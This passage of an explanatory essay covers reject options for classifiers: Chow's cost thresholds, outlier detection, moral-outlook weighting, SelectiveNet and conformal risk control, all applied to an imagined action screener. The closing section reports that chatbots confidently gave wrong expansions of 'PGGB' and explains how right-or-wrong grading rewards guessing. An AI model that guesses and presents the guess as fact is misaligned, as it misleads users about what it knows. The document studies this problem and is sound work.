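Making harm ten times as costly lowers the point below which the screener passes an action, but leaves the blocking point where it was. Only the cost of abstaining moves both. As it rises, the zone narrows, and a formula in Hu (2011), *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* gives the cost at which it disappears: the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. For the screener that is 10/11, or about 0.91. (With two errors that each cost 1, the formula gives the limit of one half again.)

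Hu also lets the loss from an abstention depend on the true answer, which matters if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the reviewer lets through one harmful action in ten. The loss from abstaining on a harmful action is then 0.5 plus a tenth of the 10 for letting it through, or 1.5, while the loss from abstaining on a harmless one is still 0.5. The expected loss from abstaining becomes 0.5 + *q*, and the abstention zone shrinks to between about 5.6% and 25%. A developer who assumes the reviewer is perfect will have the screener refer some actions that it should block.

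### What the rule assumes

Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are accurate, each question has a right answer and someone can state the loss from each outcome. The probabilities are never exact, even on ordinary questions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that, because of these errors, a single threshold does not give the best trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

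The loss can be modest. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) works through the case of a model that would get about 31% of items wrong if it answered them all. Correcting its confidence scores before applying one threshold saved up to 0.028 per item, where a wrong answer cost 1. Keeping the original scores and setting a separate threshold for each group of items saved about as much. The largest saving came when an abstention cost 0.15, so it was well worth an afternoon's work. (How to obtain and correct such scores is a matter for the construction of the reject option.)

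Hu notes that the cost of an error may be clear from the application, but the cost of an abstention is generally unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the problem of unknown costs by limiting how often the system may abstain. This suits a team that knows how many cases its reviewers can handle but can't estimate the cost of a mistake.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so costs of 20, 2 and 1 give the same abstention zone as 10, 1 and 0.5. A developer can also infer these ratios from the thresholds a manager would choose. If the manager would pass actions with less than a 1% chance of harm and block those above 90%, then an abstention costs a hundredth as much as passing a harmful action and a tenth as much as blocking a harmless one. The manager is therefore treating the first mistake as ten times worse than the second, and may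 want to reconsider the thresholds after learning this.

Without a cost, the threshold can't be calculated. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, the correct response in that case was to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. The six small language models tested had trouble even with complete information. They often output actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given, and changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned payoffs. Fine-tuning reduced both problems substantially. A developer using a small untuned model as a screener would do better to keep the costs out of its prompt, ask only for a probability and apply the thresholds in ordinary code.

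### Outliers

Chow's rule assumes each probability is accurate. The refund and "alphabetise the tide" both received 0.953 for "acceptable", which leaves a 4.7% chance of harm, so the screener passes both. The rule deals with only one of Schuster's two causes of abstention, ambiguity.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a confidence threshold can make arbitrarily bad decisions when some inputs belong to a category missing from the training data, even if the model's probabilities for familiar inputs are perfect. Suppose one action has an 80% chance of being acceptable and a 20% chance of being wrong. A second action has a 90% chance of belonging to no category in the training data, an 8% chance of being acceptable and a 2% chance of being wrong. A model trained only on the two verdicts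 rescales the 8% and 2% to add up to 100%, so it reports 80% acceptable and 20% wrong for both actions.

The remedy is to include the chance that the input is an outlier. In a simple version, any verdict on an outlier counts as an error. If *o* is the chance of an outlier, the expected loss from a verdict becomes *o* + (1 − *o*)(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95 and *o* = 0.3, this is 0.335. That exceeds an abstention loss of *c* = 0.2, so the system should abstain even though its confidence is far above the usual threshold of 0.8.

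Narasimhan and colleagues and *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) both derive a more general rule of this kind, which compares how common an input is among outliers with how common it is in the training data. When there are no outliers, the rule reduces to Chow's. That ratio is hard to estimate in practice because developers seldom have a good sample of the outliers their system will receive.

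Outliers can also break the other two assumptions. The request "Alphabetise the tide" has no right answer on the screener's list. A request to reorder a hospital's waiting list for kidneys may well have one, but the developer chose the cost of 10 with office tasks in mind. If a harmful change to the waiting list has a cost of 1,000 on the same scale, the screener should pass the request only when the chance of harm is below 0.05%. A model trained on refunds and meeting rooms can't estimate probabilities reliably enough to apply that threshold.

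### Contested questions

On a contested question, a probability of 0.6 for "acceptable" may mean only that about 60% of annotators would choose that label. Chow's rule requires the probability that the label is correct, which can differ from the annotators' vote share even on a quiz. As *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains, a 60% vote share is a calibrated probability only if the majority's answer is correct on 60% of the questions with that split. Checking this requires an answer key, and a contested moral question has none that both sides accept.

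Using the majority's label as the answer key makes things worse. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, studied a task in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another. They built an "oracle" that reproduced the annotators' vote shares exactly. On a standard calibration test, the oracle had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained model. Its top answer always matched the majority's, so its accuracy was 100%, but its confidence was lower because the annotators disagreed.

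A developer who corrected this "error" would push the scores on divided questions towards 1. If 60% of people reliably approve of giving the office charity fund to a birth-control campaign, the majority label is easy to predict. A screener calibrated against majority labels could then give that label a score near 1, and under Chow's rule it would give a verdict on the kind of question where it should abstain.

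The rule still makes sense if the developer redefines an error as a verdict that a randomly chosen annotator would reject. If a question splits annotators 60–40, the majority verdict then has an expected loss of 0.4. At *c* = 0.2, the screener abstains whenever more than a fifth of annotators would disagree with its verdict. This is a reasonable way to find contested questions, but it minimises disagreement rather than moral error. The screener would still give a verdict that 95% of annotators accept, even if the other 5% were right.

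People also disagree about how bad each error is. Someone who thinks contraception gravely wrong would consider passing the donation a serious error, while a supporter of the campaign might think blocking it the worse mistake. Either weighting favours one side before the screener has calculated anything.

### Weighting several moral outlooks

A system could represent several moral views and give each a weight, instead of using a single probability that an action is wrong. In a framework developed by the philosopher William MacAskill, a decision-maker assigns each moral theory a credence, or probability of being correct. An action's overall score is the sum of its scores under each theory, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

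Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, adapted this for AI systems. They replaced moral theories with outlooks inferred from people's choices, and credences with the share of people holding each outlook. Their data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each voted for or against 16 transport policies that raised or lowered car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. A statistical model sorted the commuters into three groups. One cared mainly about tax and another mainly about travel time. The largest wanted improvements in all four, especially fewer injuries.

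Policies 7 and 13 would both reduce deaths but raise travel time. Policy 7 would also reduce injuries but raise tax, while Policy 13 would reduce tax but raise injuries.

| Outlook | Share of people | Score of policy 7 | Score of policy 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax | 0.14 | −2.43 | 2.27 |
| Improvement on every count | 0.65 | 3.56 | 1.65 |
| Shorter travel time | 0.22 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| Weighted total | | 1.88 | 1.41 |

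The system chooses policy 7, although two of the three groups, with about 35% of the people, prefer policy 13. Despite the paper's title, the method ranks the options and picks the top one, however small the difference in totals, and is undecided only when they tie.

A small shift in opinion can break a tie. Suppose 60% of people hold an outlook that scores the birth-control donation at +2, 40% hold one that scores it at −3, and blocking it scores 0. The total is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the screener is undecided. If the first group grows to 61%, the total is 0.05 and the screener passes the donation.

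A developer could add a margin and have the system abstain when the lead is less than, say, 0.5. Policy 7 leads policy 13 by 0.46, so the system would abstain. But policy 7 leads policy 3, which has lower tax and travel time but more injuries and deaths, by 1.40, so the system would give a verdict even though the same two groups disagree with it. The margin measures the gap between the totals, which is a poor guide to how many people object.

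Martinho and colleagues also compared their system with one that used a single set of preferences for everybody. On 5,000 random pairs of policies, the two systems chose differently in only 85, and in those the options' scores were within about 0.15 of each other. Small differences are to be expected, because each group's score is a weighted sum of tax, time, injuries and deaths, so adding up the groups' scores gives the same result as first averaging their weights into one list. In this linear form, the method is therefore a kind of averaging, although Martinho and colleagues present it as a way to avoid averaging.

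### Objections to the weighting

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with its own list of weights. They found that averaging the lists gives the minority a smaller share of wins in disputes between the groups than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. In their model, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if its list is at right angles to the majority's, and about 13% if the lists are nearly opposed, at an angle of 150 degrees. The groups also have an incentive to exaggerate, and whenever their strategies reach an equilibrium of the kind the paper studies, the majority wins every dispute.

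*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to deriving what is right from what people prefer. Preferences are facts about people, and a culture may value members of a minority less. People may also have reasons for their preferences that have little to do with ethics. In the Dutch data, for example, 14% of the system's "moral" weight comes from commuters whose only statistically clear concern was car tax. Martinho and colleagues argue for their model partly because it fits the observed choices better, but this shows only that it describes the commuters more accurately.

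Using credences in moral theories avoids that objection but raises others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* surveys. Adding scores requires a common scale, and it is unclear what would make four extra deaths under utilitarianism better or worse than one violation of an absolute ban on killing. Some theories only rank actions, or sort them into permitted and forbidden, and supply no scores to add. The Dutch scores look comparable only because the statistical model assumes equal random variation in every group's choices.

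A common scale also creates the danger philosophers call fanaticism. If an outlook with a weight of 1% gives an action a score of −1,000, it contributes −10 to the total, which outweighs a score of +5 from every other outlook.

Other philosophers reject the whole exercise because they think what someone ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, whatever that person believes. The usual reply is that people who don't know the true principles still have to decide somehow. That reply is weaker for a screener, which can leave the decision to a person.

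Letting the weights vary with the situation, for example by giving one theory more weight in medical cases, can lead to worse verdicts. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that some ways of varying the weights can favour an action that every theory under consideration ranks below an alternative, which can't happen with fixed positive weights.

The outlooks are more useful for a reject option if the developer keeps them separate. All three Dutch groups rank the same policy first and the same policy last, so a system could give a verdict on those two. It could abstain between policies 7 and 13 and report which groups favour each. The developer would still have to decide how large a group must be for its dissent to prevent a verdict.

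## Adding a reject option to a classifier

Once a developer has decided how much doubt rules out a verdict, the screener needs a way to measure it. The easiest method is to set a threshold on the confidence score that the classifier already produces. Adding a separate detector for outliers takes more work, and training the reject option together with the classifier takes the most. The extra work does not always give better results, so the developer needs a way to compare the methods.

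### Coverage and selective risk

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) splits a system with a reject option into two functions. The function *f* picks a verdict, and *g* equals 1 if the system gives that verdict and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts.

coverage = (questions with *g* = 1) / (all questions)

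selective risk = (errors among questions with *g* = 1) / (questions with *g* = 1)

Suppose the screener's developer keeps 1,000 labelled actions out of training and tries three thresholds on them.

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 42 | 70% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the screener answers every question, as it would under forced choice. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a screener that gave one correct verdict and abstained on the other 999 questions would have a selective risk of zero.

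Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 removes 300 verdicts, of which 34 were wrong and 266 right. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, those 300 abstentions are as bad as 60 errors and prevent only 34, so the developer should stay at 0.8. If an abstention is a tenth as bad, they are as bad as 30 errors, and the stricter threshold is slightly better.

### A threshold on the confidence score

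The simplest design runs the classifier as usual, takes the largest softmax probability and abstains if it is below a threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls this method softmax response. It needs no retraining and is surprisingly hard to outperform.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything. When it used softmax response to choose which 80% of the images to answer, its error rate on those images fell to 1.05%. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary, takes more computation and reached 1.08% at the same coverage. An ensemble, which is a set of separately trained networks, can give better estimates of uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, but the developer has to train and run every network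 in it.

If a model has no usable score, a developer can get one from another model. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for image-captioning models in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. A second model converts the image and the caption into lists of numbers, and the system rejects the caption if the two lists are not similar enough. The raw similarity scores worked poorly, partly because typical scores varied between kinds of image, so the same threshold was strict for some and lenient for others. Comparing each caption's score with the scores of alternative captions helped.

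A confidence threshold is best at catching ambiguous questions. The screener might give "tell a nervous new colleague that her poor presentation went well" a probability of 0.55 for "acceptable", which is below the threshold of 0.8, so it abstains. The threshold misses any mistake the classifier makes with high confidence.

The developer can look for this failure by counting errors in each band of confidence. In the example, the screener was wrong on 108 of the 300 actions between 0.5 and 0.8 (36%), 34 of the 300 between 0.8 and 0.95 (11%), and 8 of the 400 above 0.95 (2%). If the error rate hardly fell from one band to the next, the score would be useless for deciding when to abstain. But the 1,000 held-out actions are all ordinary office tasks, so this check doesn't test outliers such as "Alphabetise the tide", which scores 0.953 and passes even the strictest of the three thresholds.

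### A separate detector for outliers

An outlier detector measures how far an input is from the training data, regardless of the classifier's verdict. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding, just before it computes the scores. The detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of each class's training examples, then measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest distribution.

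It measures that distance relative to how widely the training examples spread in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a gap of 5 is normal in the first but unusually large in the second. The developer might set the limit so that 99% of held-out office tasks fall within it.

The screener needs both the confidence score and the distance, as three actions show. The distances are invented, and the limit is 3.

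| Action | Confidence | Distance | Threshold of 0.8 alone | Outlier limit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund an overcharged customer | 0.953 | 0.6 | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Praise the poor presentation | 0.55 | 0.8 | Abstain | Verdict | Abstain |
| Alphabetise the tide | 0.953 | 7.4 | Verdict | Abstain | Abstain |

The presentation case is a familiar kind of office problem, so its distance is small and only its low confidence can trigger an abstention. The tide case gets the same confidence as the refund case, so the screener has to use distance to tell them apart. It should apply the two limits separately, because high confidence could cancel out a large distance if the signals were averaged into one number. It should also record which limit caused the abstention.

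The detector can run before the classifier. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this design a separated rejector and lists its advantages. It works with any classifier, including one already in use, it saves the computation of classifying inputs that it rejects, and it makes the reason for a rejection clear. But it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes, so developers typically use it only for outliers.

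It also misses inputs that look ordinary but differ in a detail that matters. Fitzgerald changed the correct label by editing a few words, and such edits might barely move the embedding. The request to reorder a hospital's waiting list for kidneys could have an embedding close to those of requests to reorder a meeting agenda. Rashid and colleagues add that embeddings may not form bell-shaped clouds. In their tests, detectors of this type did worse on realistic outliers than the best methods trained on examples of outliers.

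The detector can also fail by abstaining too often. If the company opens an office in another country and the detector rejects half of the new office's requests, it is probably reacting to names and currencies that are irrelevant to the verdict. The 99% limit controls how many familiar tasks the detector rejects, but not how many outliers it catches. To measure that, the developer has to collect or write some outliers and run them through the detector.

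### An extra class

A developer who can retrain the classifier may make abstention one of its outputs. The most direct way is to add a third label, "abstain", and train the classifier on examples of it, such as the mailbox and oat milk items that annotators disagreed on. The training method stays the same.

Schuster points out two drawbacks. Labelling these examples by hand is slow, and the cases that are hard for a classifier are often easy for people, so annotators may not know which ones to label. The class also covers only the kinds of abstention in its examples. Hein and colleagues showed that training a "none of these" class does not guarantee that a strange input will end up in it.

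Rashid and colleagues found a way to guarantee that the extra class scores highest on inputs far enough from the training data. In an ordinary network, each verdict's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. They compute the extra class's score from the squares of those numbers, using only positive weights. If an input is scaled up by a factor *t*, ordinary scores eventually grow in proportion to *t*, but the extra class's score grows in proportion to *t*². Suppose the leading verdict scores 3*t* and the extra class scores 0.01*t*². At *t* = 10 the scores are 30 and 1, so the verdict has the higher score. The scores are equal at *t* = 300, and beyond that the extra class scores higher by a growing margin.

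Rashid and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks that meet a mild condition, the extra class wins in this way for almost every direction. This would catch the policy affecting a hundred million people. The proof doesn't cover outliers close to the training data, such as the kidney list. For those, the method relies on a separate training set of outliers, and how well it works will depend on how closely that set resembles what users type.

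A developer can also train an extra class without labelling any examples "abstain". Every training example keeps its ordinary verdict, but the loss, which training tries to reduce, uses the penalties from Chow's rule, such as 0.2 for an abstention. A perfectly trained classifier would then follow the rule.

Training can't use these costs directly, though, because the loss jumps between 0, 0.2 and 1, which makes it impossible to tell which small adjustment would help. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced it with smoother losses that are easier to minimise. They proved that, for abstention costs up to one half, the resulting classifiers approach the best possible one as the training data grow. These classifiers only have to learn which side of the threshold each input falls on, not estimate every probability accurately.

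### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv designed SelectiveNet to learn *f* and *g* together for a coverage that the developer chooses in advance. They compare it to a student who knows she can skip half the questions on an exam and so studies only the easiest half of the topics.

The network has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head gives a verdict. The selection head gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system abstains if that number is 0.5 or less. The third head also predicts the verdict, but only during training.

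The loss for the first two heads is

selective risk + 32 × max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)².

Without the second term, the network could lower its loss by answering only a few easy questions. With a target of 80%, a coverage of 70% adds a penalty of 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, while a coverage of 79% adds 0.0032. The full training loss averages the sum of both terms with the third head's ordinary loss on every example. Without that head, the network would select a subset of the examples, possibly the wrong one, before it had learned useful features.

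On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for softmax response. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. However, the developer has to train a new SelectiveNet network for each target coverage, whereas changing the threshold for softmax response takes seconds.

Joint training may help mainly by producing a better classifier, rather than a better way to decide when to abstain. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet does better if the developer ignores its selection head and puts a threshold on the prediction head's softmax probability. Deep Gamblers, which adds a class for abstention, tended to overfit at low coverage when it used its own abstention score, and its performance fell sharply. Comparing a trained selection head with a plain threshold on the same network would show whether the head improves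 abstention.

SelectiveNet does not solve the problem of outliers either, since its training data contain none. The selection head is a small ReLU network whose output passes through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Far from the training data, the head's output will usually approach 0 or 1, for the same reason that softmax confidence becomes extreme there, and nothing in training makes 0 more likely than 1.

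### Do merged designs suspend judgement?

Schuster calls a design attached if the part that abstains is separate from the part that predicts, as with thresholds and outlier detectors. Schuster calls it merged if the classifier learns abstention as one of its own outputs, for example as an extra class. SelectiveNet also counts as merged in Schuster's scheme because it learns to predict and to abstain at the same time.

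Schuster argues that merged designs come closer to what philosophers call suspending judgement. Suspending judgement on whether an action is wrong is a third position on that question, alongside believing that it is wrong and believing that it isn't. In a screener with a threshold, the classifier has already chosen a verdict, such as "acceptable", and the threshold is then used to decide whether that choice is certain enough, which is a different question. In a merged design, the classifier chooses directly among the two verdicts and abstention.

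Adding a reject class and thresholding a classifier's confidence are less different than they look. A classifier that outputs 0.55 and 0.45 gives no answer until some code picks the larger number, and the programmer can put the threshold check before that step without changing either score. An extra class with an abstention penalty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8 both try to implement the same rule, and if both worked perfectly, they would abstain on the same questions. Someone who thinks that only one of them suspends judgement has to say that the difference lies entirely in how they are implemented. Some philosophers might accept that, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer either method.

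Schuster also concedes that an extra class trained on "abstain" labels works like any other class. A reject option without such labels is therefore the closest match to suspending judgement for lack of evidence.

Two further arguments for merged designs have more practical weight. Schuster says that these designs learn when to abstain instead of following a programmer's rule, and that developers can therefore find out which features of an input caused an abstention. The evidence is an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who smudged a tenth of their training images and gave those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, though none was labelled "abstain", and a heat map of the features that caused the abstention highlighted the smudge. When they instead randomised the labels of all the monkey pictures, the map highlighted monkey features. With a plain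 threshold, the only direct explanation for an abstention is that the score was too low.

However, an attached design can also be trained. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, on the internal states of a language model as it worked through maths problems. The probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the system stops the model when the estimate falls below a threshold. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

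This is an attached design because the language model was unchanged, but the probe learned from examples which internal states tend to precede failure. In principle, a developer could trace the probe's low estimates back to features of the input. Schuster's points about learning and explanation are therefore reasons to prefer learned reject options to fixed thresholds, whether or not the reject option is merged with the classifier.

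### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Most of these designs use a threshold to decide which inputs to answer, and a threshold set on the training data will usually answer the wrong share of inputs in use. Geifman and El-Yaniv set one for softmax response that answered 75% of the training images but only 64% of the test images, because the network was more confident about images it had trained on. SelectiveNet, trained for 75% coverage, answered 80% of the test images.

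The remedy is to set the threshold using held-out examples. To get 75% coverage, the developer sorts these examples by score and sets the threshold just above the lowest quarter. This doesn't require labels. With 1,000 examples, the true coverage is within about 4.3 percentage points of the target, with 95% confidence, according to a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality).

Measuring selective risk does require labels, and the estimate is uncertain because there are few errors. At the threshold of 0.95 the screener made 8 errors in 400 verdicts, or 2%, but its true error rate could be higher. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) chooses thresholds using the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which allows for this uncertainty. The bound here is the error rate at which 8 or fewer errors in 400 verdicts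 would occur only 5% of the time. That rate is about 3.6%, which would produce about 14 errors on average. The developer can be 95% confident that the true selective risk is no more than about 3.6%. The corresponding bound for the threshold of 0.8 is about 7.7%.

The bound is high when there are few verdicts. It is still 9.5% after 30 error-free verdicts, and getting it below 1% takes 299 error-free verdicts.

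The 3.6% bound holds only if the developer settled on 0.95 before seeing the results. If the developer tries three thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, the choice favours whichever had a lucky sample. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so there is up to a 15% chance that at least one of the three is. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by three and calculate each bound so that its chance of being too low is about 1.7%. This raises the bound for 8 errors in 400 to about 4.1%.

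Testing more thresholds requires a larger correction. The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 examples. It therefore allows each step a 0.5% chance that its bound is wrong, which raises the bound for the same 8 errors to about 4.6%.

Alternatively, the developer can choose the threshold on half of the examples and calculate the bound on the other half. This needs no correction, but it leaves less evidence for calculating the bound. Four errors in 200 verdicts give a bound of about 4.5%.

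### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses the threshold and provides a guarantee in one step. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each question that never increases as the threshold rises. For the screener, the loss could be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct verdict or an abstention. With *n* held-out questions, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which

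(errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

Adding 1 means assuming that the next question will be an error. The formula gives 15.1%, 4.3% and 0.9% for the three thresholds, so with a target of 5% the developer would choose the threshold of 0.8.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. The next question is then equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss is the average loss over all of them. Using the same data to choose the threshold doesn't invalidate the proof, because someone who could also see the next question's label would never need a stricter threshold than the one the formula picks, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

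The guarantee is an average over both the next question and the held-out sets the developer might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Some held-out sets will produce a threshold with an error rate above 5%, and others will produce one with a rate well below that. The Clopper–Pearson bound instead gives 95% confidence about the particular threshold in use. Salem and colleagues call their version of that bound conformal risk control too, so a developer who sees the name in a product's documentation should check which guarantee it refers to.

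The 5% also applies to all questions, including those on which the screener abstains. At a threshold of 0.8, the 42 errors are 4.2% of the 1,000 questions but 6% of the 700 verdicts, and 6% is the error rate that matters to someone who receives a verdict.

When a classifier can list several possible answers, the error rate across all lists can understate the error rate of its single answers. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets one threshold for whether to answer and another for how many answers to list. If there are only two possible verdicts, a list of both amounts to an abstention, and it can't be wrong. Suppose 95% of all lists contain the right verdict, but a third of them contain both. All the errors are then among the other two-thirds, so 7.5% of the single verdicts are wrong.

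Selective risk doesn't fit the original method, because it can increase when the threshold rises. If a threshold of 0.98 left 200 verdicts with 5 errors, selective risk would go from 2% back up to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail by any amount for losses that can rise with the threshold.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) rewrites the target using a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention, where α is the highest acceptable selective risk. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. For α = 3% and a threshold of 0.95, with 8 wrong verdicts and 600 abstentions in 1,000 cases, the average is (8 + 0.03 × 600) / 1,000, or 2.6%. But raising the threshold can increase the loss on a case from 0 to 0.03 by turning a correct verdict into an abstention.

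One general fix, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) calls loss monotonization, replaces each question's loss with the highest it reaches at the current threshold or any stricter one. This doesn't work here because the system abstains on every question at the strictest threshold, so each question's loss would be at least α at every threshold. The average loss could then never fall far enough below α to offset the added 1, and the system would abstain on everything.

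Angelopoulos instead measures how much the result changes when one held-out question is added or removed. If it barely changes, the guarantee nearly holds, and a small safety margin makes up the difference. In a test on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with 1,000 held-out images and a target of 90% accuracy, the margin was 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy from very slightly below 90% to slightly above. The margin is estimated from resampled data, and no one has yet proved that the estimate is always large enough.

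### Where the guarantee stops

All of these bounds assume that future questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. Eight errors in 400 verdicts on office tasks can't be used to estimate how often the screener would be wrong about kidney waiting lists. Collecting another 10,000 office tasks would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to hospital questions. The guarantee therefore does not cover questions outside the system's competence, where a reject option matters most.

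Even a few such questions can raise selective risk far above the calculated bound. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions in use are outliers, that all of them receive confidence above 0.95, and that any verdict on them counts as an error. The other 950 questions produce 380 verdicts with about 8 errors. With the outliers, there are about 58 errors in 430 verdicts, a selective risk of about 13%, although the developer correctly calculated a bound of 3.6%. If an outlier detector caught 40 of the 50, selective risk would fall to about 4.5%, still above the bound.

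Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated thresholds for three small language models on multiple-choice questions, then changed the proportion of questions from each group. With a single threshold for all questions, error rates exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. When they changed the wording of the prompts, recalibrating on new held-out data restored the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable, but reweighting office tasks will not show how the screener handles questions about kidneys.

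Contested questions have no agreed label. If the developer leaves them out of the held-out set, the bound doesn't cover them. If the developer gives them the majority's label, the bound limits only how often the classifier disagrees with the majority on them. It is better to label them "abstain" and count any verdict on them as an error. The bound then covers them too, provided that the contested questions in the held-out set resemble those users will ask.

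A change in coverage can show that the questions have changed, which the formulas don't detect. At a threshold of 0.95, the screener gave verdicts on 40% of the held-out actions. If that share drifts to 25% or 60% in use, the developer can tell, without labelling any new questions, that they are no longer like the held-out ones. A steady 40% is weaker evidence that the questions have stayed the same, since new outliers with high confidence may have replaced familiar questions. The developer should therefore still label a random sample of recent verdicts from time to time.

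## Getting a language model to abstain

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", so it doesn't need an extra class or a second output. The hard part is getting it to abstain on the right questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

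Some of this guessing starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. An obscure person's birthday may appear in that text only once, and other people's birthdays don't help to predict it. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

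### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and an abstention scores zero. Some answer always has a chance above zero of being right, so abstaining never gives the best expected score, however little the model knows. Developers compare training methods and model versions by these scores, so they tend to keep the ones that lead to guessing.

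Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer with factual errors can score 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The score in the last column is calculated from the other columns, with one point subtracted for each error.

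| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer.

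### Scoring with a penalty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses 3. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.75. At 0.80 an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 0.70 it loses 0.2. For a penalty of *L*, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.50 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.90.

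This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses the model 4 points and an abstention loses it 1. The loss from abstaining is a quarter of the loss from an error, which again gives a threshold of 0.75. The screener needed 95% confidence to call an action acceptable when the loss was 10 for passing a harmful action and 0.5 for abstaining. On the quiz scale, a 95% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer.

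Some benchmarks already penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions and an index from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, so answering raises its expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit a general quiz, but it is far too low for the screener.

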